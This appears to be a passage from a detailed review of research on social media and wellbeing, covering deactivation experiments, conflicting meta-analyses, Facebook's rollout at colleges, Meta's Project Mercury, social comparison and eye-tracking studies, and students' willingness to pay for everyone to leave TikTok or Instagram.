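| Emotional state (all three combined) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
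| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |

These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one step on the scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The effect on anxiety was too small to distinguish from zero on either platform.

Allcott and colleagues compare the effect of leaving each platform with that of the average psychological intervention, such as a course of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which improves wellbeing by 0.27 SD. The effect of leaving Facebook was 22% as large, and the effect of leaving Instagram was 15% as large. In the weeks around the election, emotional state in the control groups fell by 0.07 to 0.09 SD, and leaving Facebook offset more than half of that drop.

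The Instagram result is also less certain. The study tested 61 main outcomes, most of them political, so a few could pass the usual threshold by chance. To account for this, the researchers calculated q-values, which estimate the share of false alarms among results at least as strong as the one in question. They had committed in advance to a threshold of 0.05, and the q-value was 0.002 for Facebook but 0.139 for Instagram. Without this correction, the Instagram result would have passed (p = 0.016). A reader interested only in mood, not the political outcomes, could reasonably give the Instagram result more weight than its q-value suggests.

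Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), enough to move the median woman to about the 54th percentile. The effects on young men and on older users of both sexes were less than half as large, and none was clearly different from zero. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the differences among the four Instagram groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.062). The result for young women therefore fits widespread worries about Instagram, but another experiment is needed to confirm it. Unlike the 2020 study, this one found no clear sign that people who felt worse at the start benefited more.

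About a quarter of participants also let the researchers track which apps they used on their phones. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps did not detectably change because they spent all of the freed time on other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Twitter and web browsers. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer minutes on apps overall, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps, including four extra minutes on Instagram.

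The Instagram experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing Instagram with other apps rather than with seeing friends in person. If the woman at the gym left Instagram, she might see just as many fit strangers on TikTok. Even if leaving one platform has a small effect, leaving all of them could have a larger one, but the study cannot show whether it does.

### How far to trust the result

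By chance, the people paid to leave Facebook had felt worse than the control group before the experiment began. The researchers adjusted for starting mood, as they had already planned to. Some participants did not finish the final survey (10% for Facebook and 13% for Instagram), and people in the deactivation groups were about two percentage points more likely to finish. Even under the least favourable assumptions about who dropped out, leaving Facebook improved emotional state. Under the same assumptions, leaving Instagram could have had no effect or done very slight harm.

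Several of the researchers worked for Meta. The academics on the team took no payment and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

Allcott and colleagues also used the experiment to check the kind of evidence that most earlier studies relied on. They analysed their data as if nothing had been randomised, first by comparing people who used the platforms more with people who used them less, and then by following the same people over time. Both methods gave results that differed unpredictably from the experimental ones, and some pointed in the wrong direction. This is a reason to be cautious about the surveys and diary studies, even those that compare each person only with themselves.

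### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

In many smaller trials, researchers have asked people to quit social media or use it less, and reviews that pool these trials reach different conclusions. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson reported that social media experiments gave little evidence of any effect on mental health. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), by Lemahieu and colleagues, found no effect. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), by Burnell, Meter and colleagues, found a small benefit, as did *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026. In the table, positive numbers mean that people felt better with less social media.

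| Review | Studies | What participants did | Outcomes | Effect in SD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | Mostly quit or cut down | Wellbeing and symptoms combined | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 | Quit completely | Positive mood, negative mood, life satisfaction | None significant |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | Quit or cut down | Any subjective wellbeing measure | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
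| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | Quit or cut down for at least a day | Depressive symptoms | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) |

Ferguson's results and those of Burnell and colleagues differ less than their conclusions suggest. Each average lies inside the other's confidence interval, so both sets of trials could reflect the same true effect of, say, 0.12 SD, even though only one of the intervals includes zero.

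Ferguson's choice of studies explains part of the gap. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a detailed and hostile blog post, points out that six of his 27 studies were laboratory experiments in which people looked at social media for half an hour or less. The post also disputes how he coded several results. He gave his most negative score, −0.365, to a study whose lead researcher, Andrew Lepp, agreed with the blogger that its findings pointed the other way. Ferguson replied that he was comfortable with his interpretation. His interval only just includes zero, so correcting one or two such scores could have made his result statistically significant, though still small.

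Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has done great harm to teenagers, made similar criticisms in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published on After Babel, and again in the World Happiness Report (2026). They also argue that taking a break relieves depression and anxiety, and that Ferguson hid this effect by mixing in studies that measured only general wellbeing.

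Ferguson's scores fit this argument. Shores of Academia calculates that experiments measuring depression or anxiety averaged 0.22 SD, while those measuring only other kinds of wellbeing averaged −0.03 SD. The same post elsewhere gives 0.27 and −0.12, so the exact figures are uncertain. The argument could also explain why Lemahieu and colleagues, who did not look at depression or anxiety, found no effect. But the larger reviews do not show this difference. Burnell and colleagues found effects of 0.17 SD on positive measures, such as life satisfaction, and 0.18 SD on negative ones, such as depressive symptoms. In the 2026 preprint, the largest effect was on wellbeing, at 0.36 SD, although with a wide interval of 0.10 to 0.63.

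The length of the break may matter too. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) removed seven of Ferguson's studies that did not test a reduction and grouped the rest by length of break. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 SD, while longer ones made them feel better, by 0.156 SD. Haidt and Rausch attribute the early harm to withdrawal, as when someone gives up cigarettes.

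This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Shores of Academia counts only three single-day experiments among Ferguson's studies. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* found that people who restricted their use had fewer negative and positive feelings and did not crave social media more, which does not look like withdrawal. The paper also describes a trial in which limiting use to ten minutes a day for nine weeks had no effect on wellbeing.

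The reviews also disagree about duration. The 2026 preprint found that longer breaks reduced depressive symptoms more. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a review of 20 trials, found that duration mattered only for negative measures. Lemahieu and colleagues found no relationship, and Burnell and colleagues found no consistent one. Nobody assigned the trials' lengths at random, so the longer ones may also have differed in their participants or questions.

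On balance, the pooled trials point to a small benefit from breaks of a week or more, though its size is less certain. The three later reviews cannot have included the 2025 deactivation study, because each pooled fewer people than the 17,802 who completed its Facebook experiment alone. That study found effects of 0.04 to 0.06 SD, about a third of the pooled averages or less. Publication bias may have inflated those averages, and many of the trials restricted several platforms at once, which is a bigger change than giving up one. The quality of the trials is also a concern. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a 2023 systematic review, rated 22 of its 23 studies as low quality, mainly because of how they selected participants and because participants knew which group they were in.

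### Asking people to cut down

A 2018 trial by Melissa Hunt and colleagues suggested that people can benefit from using social media less, without quitting. They asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day. The students became less lonely, and those who had been most depressed at the start had fewer depressive symptoms, though most other measures did not change.

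*For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises four attempts to reproduce this finding, reported in 2026 by Andrea Howard of Carleton University and her students. In the first three studies, the researchers randomly selected some of 644 iPhone users under 30 and asked them to limit social media for three weeks, usually to half an hour a day. Participants sent in screenshots of their phones' screen-time records. Those asked to cut back felt no better than those who carried on as usual.

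The participants also barely cut down. They had been using social media for nearly three hours a day, and only 10% of those with a limit kept to half an hour for even one week. In the fourth study, of 229 people, the researchers doubled the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit didn't meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day.

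These studies show that asking unmotivated young adults to use their phones less does not work, but they provide much less evidence about what would happen if people did use them less. Scaling up the difference between groups, as in the deactivation experiment, would not help. If a request cut use by only 5%, dividing the difference by 0.05 would make its margin of error 20 times as large. The deactivation experiment was informative because its $150 payment got people to comply.

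Limits may work better for people who want help. The World Happiness Report describes a trial with 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25, in which those who cut their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious and slept better than those who did not.

A much broader test is under way. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries either reduce their social media use for two weeks or carry on as usual. The team will measure their wellbeing, news knowledge, attitudes to other groups and exposure to hostility online. *Nature* provisionally accepted the paper before the main data collection, so the results cannot affect whether it is published. Data collection runs through 2026, and the team is withholding its pilot results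 because it also wants people to predict the outcome.

With 8,000 participants, the trial should be able to detect an average effect of about 0.06 SD. Differences between countries will be harder to detect, because an average of 350 people per country would leave a margin of error of roughly ±0.2 SD in each. The researchers plan to compare groups of countries by income, inequality and democracy, which should help.

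### Who takes part and what they expect

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the deactivation experiment. Most of the others never clicked the invitation, as happens with most online invitations. But the study also excluded people who wanted more than $25 a week to leave, who may get the most from the platform or find it hardest to stop using. The researchers weighted their results to match the platforms' users on characteristics such as race, education and party, but they could not correct for differences they did not measure.

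Studies are more likely to overstate the benefit of a break when participants choose whether to take one. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 of 373 young adults opted for a week's detox, and their depressive symptoms fell by about a quarter, or 0.37 SD. That drop is well above the average in randomised trials. People who choose a detox may expect it to help, or may start one at a low point from which they would have recovered anyway.

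Random assignment deals with the second problem but not the first, since participants know whether they have left Instagram and have heard for years that social media is bad for them. In many trials the control group carries on as usual, so only the other group has any reason to expect an improvement. Giving the control group a week off, as Allcott and colleagues did, reduces this difference, but people who gave up Facebook for six weeks may still have expected a larger improvement than those who gave it up for one.

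The trials also provide little evidence about younger teenagers, whom many governments now want to keep off social media. Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Candice Odgers found 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media, none of which included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*. The average restriction lasted about 16 days. Eight studies found no effect, and another eight found that people felt worse in some way, such as feeling lonelier. Some of the reviewers declare ties to social media companies, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* notes, but their finding about participants' ages is easy to check.

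### Leaving while friends stay

Taking a few weeks off social media also differs from never having joined. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, imagines a teenager who has picked up a habit of comparing herself with others after two years of heavy use. If she quits for three weeks, the habit may well persist. A trial would then find little benefit from quitting, even if joining had done her considerable harm. Any benefit of quitting may also wear off as she gets used to it, in which case a short trial would overstate the lasting benefit.

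Her friends matter as well. Almost all trials test what happens when one person leaves and the people around her stay. Felton distinguishes this from what would happen if everyone left:

effect of leaving alone = her wellbeing if only she leaves − her wellbeing if nobody leaves

effect of everyone leaving = her wellbeing if everyone leaves − her wellbeing if nobody leaves

Suppose that Alice's social media use lowers her wellbeing by 0.10 SD. Her friends' use lowers it by another 0.05 SD, because they show posts to her at lunch and their low moods affect hers. If she alone leaves, she misses plans they make online, which lowers her wellbeing by 0.04 SD. Her net gain is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 SD, the same as the Facebook result. If everyone left, she wouldn't miss those plans, and her gain would be 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 SD, two and a half times as much.

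These numbers are invented, and other numbers would give a different answer. If her friends' use benefits her, perhaps because they hear about parties online and bring her along, everyone leaving could help her less than leaving alone would. Felton's argument therefore shows that small effects in trials do not rule out large effects of social media on a whole generation, though it does not show that such effects exist.

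The 2026 preprint estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. The same gap weakens this forecast, which assumes that effects measured mostly in college-aged people who cut down while others carried on would also hold if everyone cut down together.

Researchers could measure the effect of everyone leaving by randomising whole schools instead of individual students. The closest existing evidence is on Facebook's arrival, as it spread from one American college to the next in 2004 and 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that this worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD, an effect about 40% larger than the improvement in emotional state from leaving Facebook in 2020. Their estimate captures the effect of people joining for the first time alongside their friends, but it is a poor guide to the effect of today's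 curated feeds because Facebook had no news feed then.

Australia barred under-16s from social media in December 2025, but ScienceBlog reported that about 70% of their accounts were still active three months later, so even a national ban may not show what happens when everyone leaves. In interviews for the UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026), 13- to 17-year-olds who had tried restrictions described better sleep, mood and concentration. These benefits seemed more likely to last when young people saw the limits as a shared norm rather than something imposed on them alone.

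## How much of the harm comes from comparison

If the woman at the gym leaves Instagram for six weeks, she stops seeing the fitness influencer, but also the news, arguments and friends' messages on the app, and she may go to bed earlier. Some of these changes probably improve her mood and others worsen it. Suppose that escaping comparison raises her mood by 0.08 SD, extra sleep raises it by 0.02 SD and losing touch with friends lowers it by 0.06 SD. A deactivation experiment would record a gain of 0.04 SD, about what Allcott and colleagues found for Instagram, even though comparison had done twice that much harm. With other numbers, comparison could account for none of the gain.

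### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Studying a platform with fewer features can narrow the question. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, reached other American colleges in stages, and opened to the public in September 2006. According to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the early site had profiles and friend lists but no content feed or general photo sharing.

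In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered arrival as a natural experiment. They worked out when 775 colleges gained access, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health from 2000 to 2008. The survey didn't record who used Facebook, but the first 100 colleges had about 86 users for every 100 undergraduates by September 2005, so students with access usually had an account.

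A straight comparison of colleges with and without Facebook would mislead, because selective colleges got it first and their students already had worse mental health. Comparing each college before and after would also mislead if students everywhere were becoming more depressed. The researchers dealt with both problems by comparing changes:

effect = change at colleges that gained Facebook − change over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same

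Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 27% to 31% at a college that gains Facebook, and from 24% to 26% at one that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. Subtracting removes the difference in the colleges' starting rates and the effect of anything that influenced both equally.

This comparison works only if mental health at the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Nobody can observe that directly, but Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the colleges were diverging in the semesters before Facebook arrived. They also compared students in the same survey at the same college who had had Facebook access for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. Those with longer access had worse mental health, and this result doesn't depend on the two colleges following similar trends.

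Overall, access to Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. That is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and corresponds to an estimated 2 percentage point increase in the share of students with depression, from 25% before. Depression and anxiety worsened most. The effect also grew with longer access, up to five semesters, which is some evidence that the harm from Facebook builds up rather than wearing off as people get used to it.

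### Signs of unfavourable comparison

Braghieri and colleagues think comparison is the leading explanation for the harm. They first looked at students who might expect to compare badly with their classmates: those who lived off campus, belonged to no fraternity or sorority, had credit card debt, worked part-time or were overweight. Facebook's estimated effect was larger in all five groups, though the difference was clear only for students who lived off campus or had credit card debt, and when the researchers combined all five characteristics into an index. Allowing for how prone students were to mental illness in general barely changed the results, so that doesn't explain the larger effects.

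However, these groups differ from other students in many ways. A student who lives off campus may use Facebook more because she has fewer other ways to find out what is going on. Any harm from Facebook would then be larger for her, whether or not it came from comparison. She may also feel left out when she sees posts about a party she wasn't invited to. Braghieri and colleagues count this fear of missing out as related to comparison, but being left out can hurt even someone who never compares her social life with other people's. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other reasons for the differences.

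They then tested whether Facebook changed what students believed about each other. After it arrived, students thought that their peers drank more at parties and that more of them drank regularly. Their own reported drinking changed much less. Beliefs shifted most among students living off campus, who probably relied more on Facebook to judge what others were doing. Beliefs about illegal drugs didn't change, which makes sense because drinking was common on Facebook profiles and drug use was rarely visible.

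Facebook did not make beliefs about drinking more accurate, and on one of the three measures it made them less accurate. This helps to explain how comparison could lower average wellbeing at all. If students compared themselves with the typical classmate and judged correctly, about half would learn that they were better off than they had thought and half that they were worse off. If they mistook selected posts for ordinary life, most of them could come out behind. (Average wellbeing could also fall among students who judged correctly, if coming out behind hurts more than coming out ahead helps.)

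The belief results are good evidence that students took what they saw at face value, but those results are about drinking, not how students rated themselves. A student who overestimates how much others drink might feel either boring or sensible by comparison.

There was less evidence for explanations other than comparison. If Facebook harmed students by distracting them, more should have reported problems with the internet or computer games. The share who did rose by about 5%, which was too little to distinguish from no change. Drug use and relationships didn't change significantly either. Students were also no more likely than before to answer the survey's questions about mental health, which suggests they hadn't become more willing to admit to poor mental health.

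Lost sleep is harder to rule out as a cause of the harm. The study's estimates rose for every condition that students blamed for worse academic performance, including sleep difficulties. This doesn't show that Facebook kept students awake, because poor sleep can be a symptom of depression as well as a cause.

Effects on anorexia and bulimia were close to zero. If comparison caused the other harm, people were probably comparing their social lives more than their bodies, which would make sense on a website with few photos. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the pictures of thin and fit women used in laboratory experiments.

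Facebook also had no ranked feed at the time, so ranking cannot have caused the harm. Students could see selected highlights of their classmates' lives by visiting their profiles. Braghieri and colleagues think ranking, video and smartphones may have made matters worse since then, but that comparison may also have weakened as Facebook grew beyond people's immediate peers.

### Project Mercury

Meta's researchers measured comparison directly when they paused people's use of Facebook. The results are known mainly from *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. An unredacted version became public in November 2025.

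In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment with the survey company Nielsen, under the code name Project Mercury. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while others carried on as normal, and to combine surveys with records of what people did on the platforms and on their phones. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to an internal presentation from September 2020. Meta then ended the project.

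Meta says the pilot study's method was flawed. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes posts by Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who wrote that the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome participants' expectations, and that it could not. He said it showed only that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped".

Expectations are a problem in trials like this one, but the pattern Stone describes could also arise if people were right about what Facebook did to them. A woman who notices she feels worse after scrolling will believe Facebook is bad for her and will also benefit from leaving. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to change people's expectations separately from their Facebook use, for example by telling some participants that most people feel no different after a break.

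Some Meta employees also doubted the company's explanation. In messages quoted in the brief, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could account for the whole effect, and a researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Lawyers for one side chose these extracts. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) notes that the underlying documents were not public and that Meta had asked the court to strike them. They were still largely out of public view in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*.

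The passage on the pilot does not give the number of participants, the effect sizes, the margins of error or the wording of the questions, so outside readers cannot tell whether comparison fell by closer to 0.05 SD or 0.5 SD, or whether it fell more than depression did.

Even with full figures, the pilot would answer only part of the question. If participants reported how often they compared themselves with others on Facebook, that number would fall almost automatically once they stopped using it. A fall in comparison overall would be more informative, because it would mean that comparison elsewhere had not fully replaced comparison on Facebook. Neither result would show that participants felt less depressed because they compared themselves less.

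### Clues from who benefits

The deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of comparison either, but some of its results fit that explanation better than others do. Young women seemed to benefit most from leaving Instagram, as one would expect if idealised pictures of women caused the harm. But that result is tentative, and young women may also differ from other users in how much unwanted contact they get or how late at night they scroll.

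Those who left Instagram spent just as long on their phones as before, because other apps took up the time. Extra sleep or more time with friends is therefore a less likely reason that they felt better, and relief from something specific to Instagram is a more likely one, with comparison an obvious candidate. But if they then saw similar people on TikTok, they may have compared themselves with others only slightly less than before.

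Comparison explains the Facebook results less well. People over 35 seemed to benefit more than younger users from leaving Facebook, but teenagers compared themselves most in the 18-country survey. The experiment ran in the weeks before a presidential election, so political news may also have contributed. If news were the main cause, people who followed politics closely should have gained more from leaving, but there was no clear difference by political engagement. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because people who dislike politics may be most bothered by seeing it in their feeds.

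Clinicians tend to blame comparison. In 2022 Meta surveyed and interviewed more than 1,000 mental health professionals, and according to a finding quoted in the brief, they cited encouraging negative comparison more often than any other harm to patients. Clinicians see only people who are already unwell, and much of what they know about a patient's Instagram use comes from the patient.

### Why mediation analysis cannot settle it

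Researchers often try to divide up an effect statistically, using mediation analysis. To estimate how much of the benefit of leaving comes from reduced comparison, they multiply two numbers and divide by the total:

share due to comparison = (a × b) / total effect of leaving

Here a is how much leaving social media changes comparison, and b is how much a change in comparison alters mood. If people are randomly assigned to leave, the experiment gives trustworthy estimates of a and of the total effect of leaving on mood. It doesn't give a trustworthy estimate of b, because nobody randomly assigned participants to compare themselves more or less. That estimate comes from the correlation between comparison and mood, which could arise because low mood makes people compare themselves more or because something else affects both.

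Suppose leaving Facebook lowers comparison by 0.25 SD. In the diaries of German children, mood was 0.24 SD lower on days when upward comparison was 1 SD higher. If comparison caused that whole difference, the drop in comparison would improve mood by 0.06 SD (0.25 × 0.24), which is the whole benefit that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook. If comparison caused only a third of the difference, the improvement would be 0.02 SD (0.25 × 0.08), or a third of the benefit. The experiment would produce the same data in both cases, so it can't show which is right.

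The correlation between comparison and mood probably overstates b, the effect of comparison on mood. Chinese students in a worse mood went on to compare themselves more, so part of the correlation reflects the effect of mood on comparison. Sleep could also contribute. If people who leave Facebook sleep better, and well-rested people are happier and compare themselves less, then comparison will fall as mood rises even if neither affects the other. Researchers can adjust for sleep if they measured it, but not for causes they didn't think of. Poor measurement can instead make the estimate too low, because answers to a vague question about comparison will correlate only weakly with mood even if comparison matters a great deal.

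The harm may not divide into separate shares. Suppose seeing an influencer bothers a woman only when she is tired, and scrolling late makes her tired. Either removing the influencer from her feed or a good night's sleep would prevent all of the harm, so the influencer and the tiredness would each be responsible for 100% of it.

### An experiment on comparison alone

To find out what comparison does, researchers would have to change it and leave the rest of the feed as it was. They could recruit regular Instagram users and, for a random half of them, spend several weeks replacing the posts most likely to prompt upward comparison. For example, they might replace an influencer's photo of her stomach muscles with an exercise demonstration by someone of ordinary build. For the other half, they would replace the same number of posts, chosen at random. Participants would not know which group they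 were in, and everyone would keep their news, messages and friends.

Several times a day, and again some weeks after the experiment ended, participants would report their mood and how much they had compared themselves with others. The replacement posts would need to hold people's attention about as well as the originals, because otherwise people might put their phones down sooner and the experiment would also be testing the effect of shorter sessions. The software would also have to identify which posts bother which users, since a photo of a new kitchen may bother someone who can't afford one but not a student.

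The experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. If comparison accounted for only a third of that effect, each group would need about 39,000 people. Adjusting for how people felt at the start would reduce these numbers, but a trial this large would be much easier to run with a platform's help.

Existing experiments only partly test how much of the harm comes from comparison. A week-long experiment by Casale and colleagues changed whom participants compared themselves with, but it added comparisons to their lives and removed none. Trials that hide like counts alter real feeds, but they remove only one cue for comparison and leave the enviable photos in place.

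## Why people keep looking at posts that make them feel worse

The woman at the gym looks at a fitness influencer's photo for ten seconds and opens the profile instead of scrolling past, even if the photo makes her feel worse. Several things could hold her attention, and only some of them benefit her.

### Choosing to look up

People often choose to compare themselves with someone better off, even though it usually makes them feel worse. Gerber and colleagues found this preference, and publication bias does not seem to explain it. They also estimated the strength of contrast, which is when people's views of themselves shift away from the person they compare themselves with. When experimenters varied how well participants did relative to someone else, the effect estimates ranged from −0.65 to −0.75 for participants' views of their ability and from −0.65 to −0.83 for their feelings.

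Those figures probably overstate the harm of comparing upward. Few of the studies had a group that made no comparison, so most measured the difference between comparing upward and comparing downward. In the studies that did have such a group, the two directions had effects of similar size, which suggests that comparing upward accounts for roughly half of the difference. That is still substantial harm, and Gerber and colleagues treat people's willingness to accept it as an unresolved question.

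A feed full of very fit strangers may also include few people who are about as fit as the user, so a user who looks at the strangers isn't necessarily rejecting a more comfortable comparison.

### Looking at what one worries about

A woman who dislikes her stomach may look at other women's stomachs because the subject matters to her. Researchers can test this with eye trackers, which record where on a screen someone looks and for how long. *Is body dissatisfaction related to an attentional bias towards low weight bodies* (House, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 34 studies of 2,857 women from the general population. The studies that tracked gaze provided some evidence that women who were less satisfied with their own bodies looked more at thin ones, but studies that measured attention in other ways, such as by recording brain activity, provided none.

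A preregistered study has since failed to find the link, even with eye tracking. Crisp, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *No association between body dissatisfaction and attentional bias towards lower-weight bodies*, showed women pairs of photos of the same person, one altered to look thinner and the other heavier. Each pair stayed on screen for six seconds. The 57 women in the analysis spent 39.7% of that time looking at the thinner body and 36.6% looking at the heavier one, a difference that could be due to chance. Women who were more dissatisfied with their bodies looked at the thinner body slightly less, if anything, and this trend disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age and body mass index.

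*Thinstagram* (Scott, Pinkosova et al., 2022) used a more realistic layout, in which 60 young women looked freely at grids of 12 Instagram-style pictures. They looked at each thin body for about 1.0 seconds in total, compared with 0.86 seconds for average bodies and 0.64 seconds for overweight ones. But women who were less satisfied with their own bodies looked at and returned to the pictures less often. The correlations were only about 0.2, and the analysis treated 360 measurements from 60 women as independent, which makes the result seem more certain than it is.

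Averages like these could hide opposite reactions. Crisp and colleagues suggest that some dissatisfied women may keep checking thin bodies while others avoid them to protect themselves. People with eating disorders may also react differently, but Crisp and colleagues excluded anyone who reported one. Scott and colleagues describe older research in which people with symptoms of an eating disorder looked at the parts of other people's bodies they found beautiful, while healthy participants looked at the parts they found ugly.

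Worry may affect where people look within a picture more than which picture they look at. In *Visual and cognitive processing of thin-ideal Instagram images* (2020), Scott and colleagues showed 181 women Instagram photos of thin models. They report that women who were more anxious about their thighs looked longer at the model's thighs, whether the comments beside the photo praised it or called it unrealistic. Women who were anxious about their waists looked longer at the model's waist only when the comments were flattering.

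*Body Dissatisfaction and Body-Related Attentional Bias* notes that even a clear association would not show which factor causes the other. These studies also cover only bodies, and a student who worries about her grades might react quite differently to a classmate's post about a prize.

### Looking for information or a goal

People may compare themselves with others to learn how to do better, as well as to find out how they are doing. The woman at the gym might study the photo and learn how the influencer holds the bar, but feel worse about her own body. This may be one reason only 45% of the Facebook users who remembered a post that made them feel worse wished they had not seen it.

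A person's motive for looking might change how the comparison feels. *Attentional Biases Towards Body-Related Stimuli in Healthy Males*, a systematic review, describes a 2012 eye-tracking study by Nikkelen and colleagues in which participants watched either a commercial with a muscular man or a neutral one. Average body dissatisfaction did not differ between the groups afterwards. Participants who looked more at the abdomen were more dissatisfied if they had watched the neutral commercial, but less dissatisfied if they had watched the one with the muscular man.

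One speculative explanation is that people who judge themselves against a muscular man feel dissatisfied, while people who look for ways to become like him may feel inspired. Dissatisfied viewers may instead have looked away from his abdomen because it bothered them. The experiments with travel posts provide better evidence that idealised pictures can inspire people, but they did not test whether people look at such pictures for inspiration.

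### Envy

Envy could bring someone back to a profile for different reasons. Someone who feels benign envy might revisit an influencer's profile to copy her training routine, while someone who feels malicious envy might return to check whether the influencer has gained weight.

However, there is little evidence that envy makes people look more. *Body Image and Voluntary Gaze Behaviors towards Physique-Salient Images* measured participants' body-related envy and body appreciation, then recorded where they chose to look. Neither measure correlated with how much they looked at an ideal physique. Envy also does not reliably lead to imitation. In the experiment by Grubbs and Henniger, fitness influencers made participants envious but did not motivate them to exercise.

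### Habit

People also open apps with no particular post in mind, because they usually do at that time of day or because they get a notification. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people who felt both that Facebook harmed their lives and that they couldn't control their use received 27.4% more notifications than other users and responded to a larger share of them. These differences were small, at 0.15 and 0.18 SD, and could result from heavy use as well as cause it, since people who comment a lot get more replies.

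The 2020 deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues provides stronger evidence of habit. Several weeks after being paid to stay off Facebook for a month, participants were using it 22% less than the control group, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Only 5% kept their accounts deactivated. If people decided each time whether Facebook was worth opening, a month away should have made no difference unless they had learned something from it. They may well have, since 80% said deactivating had been good for them, so the lower use could reflect both a weaker habit and a changed opinion.

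Habit explains why the woman opens Instagram better than why she spends ten seconds on one photo.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

She may also use Instagram because her friends do. In a *product market trap*, people use a product because others use it, even though they would prefer it did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested for such traps on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students.

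The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would need if all other participating students at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much users would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students, including themselves, deactivate their accounts. The table shows the average answers.

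| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user, after others have been offered money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would later draw an offer at random, and a selected student would be paid that amount for leaving if the offer was above the lowest price she had accepted. Asking for more than she needed would only risk losing a deal she wanted.

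The difference between the first and last rows is the cost of being left out:

price of leaving alone = value of the platform existing + cost of being without it while others use it

The average TikTok user wanted $55 a month to quit while others stayed, but valued the app's existence at −$24. The difference, $79, is the cost of being left out. For Instagram, that cost was $53. A researcher who measured only the payment for quitting alone would conclude that TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user, when most of that payment was compensation for missing out.

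Individual answers varied widely around the averages. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave the platform. The median TikTok user would pay $10, while the median Instagram user would want to receive $10. Among students who did not use the platforms, 83% would pay for others to leave TikTok and 56% for others to leave Instagram, although the Instagram sample included only 25 non-users.

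Bursztyn and colleagues also asked whether students would prefer to live in a world without each platform. Overall, 57% said yes for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. Among users, 33% said yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram. Fewer TikTok users wanted the platform gone from the world than would pay for a month without it on campus, perhaps because some wanted a shared break without losing it permanently.

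A general dislike of technology probably doesn't explain these answers. Only 5% of students asked about navigation apps wanted a world without them, and users of those apps placed a positive value on everyone having them.

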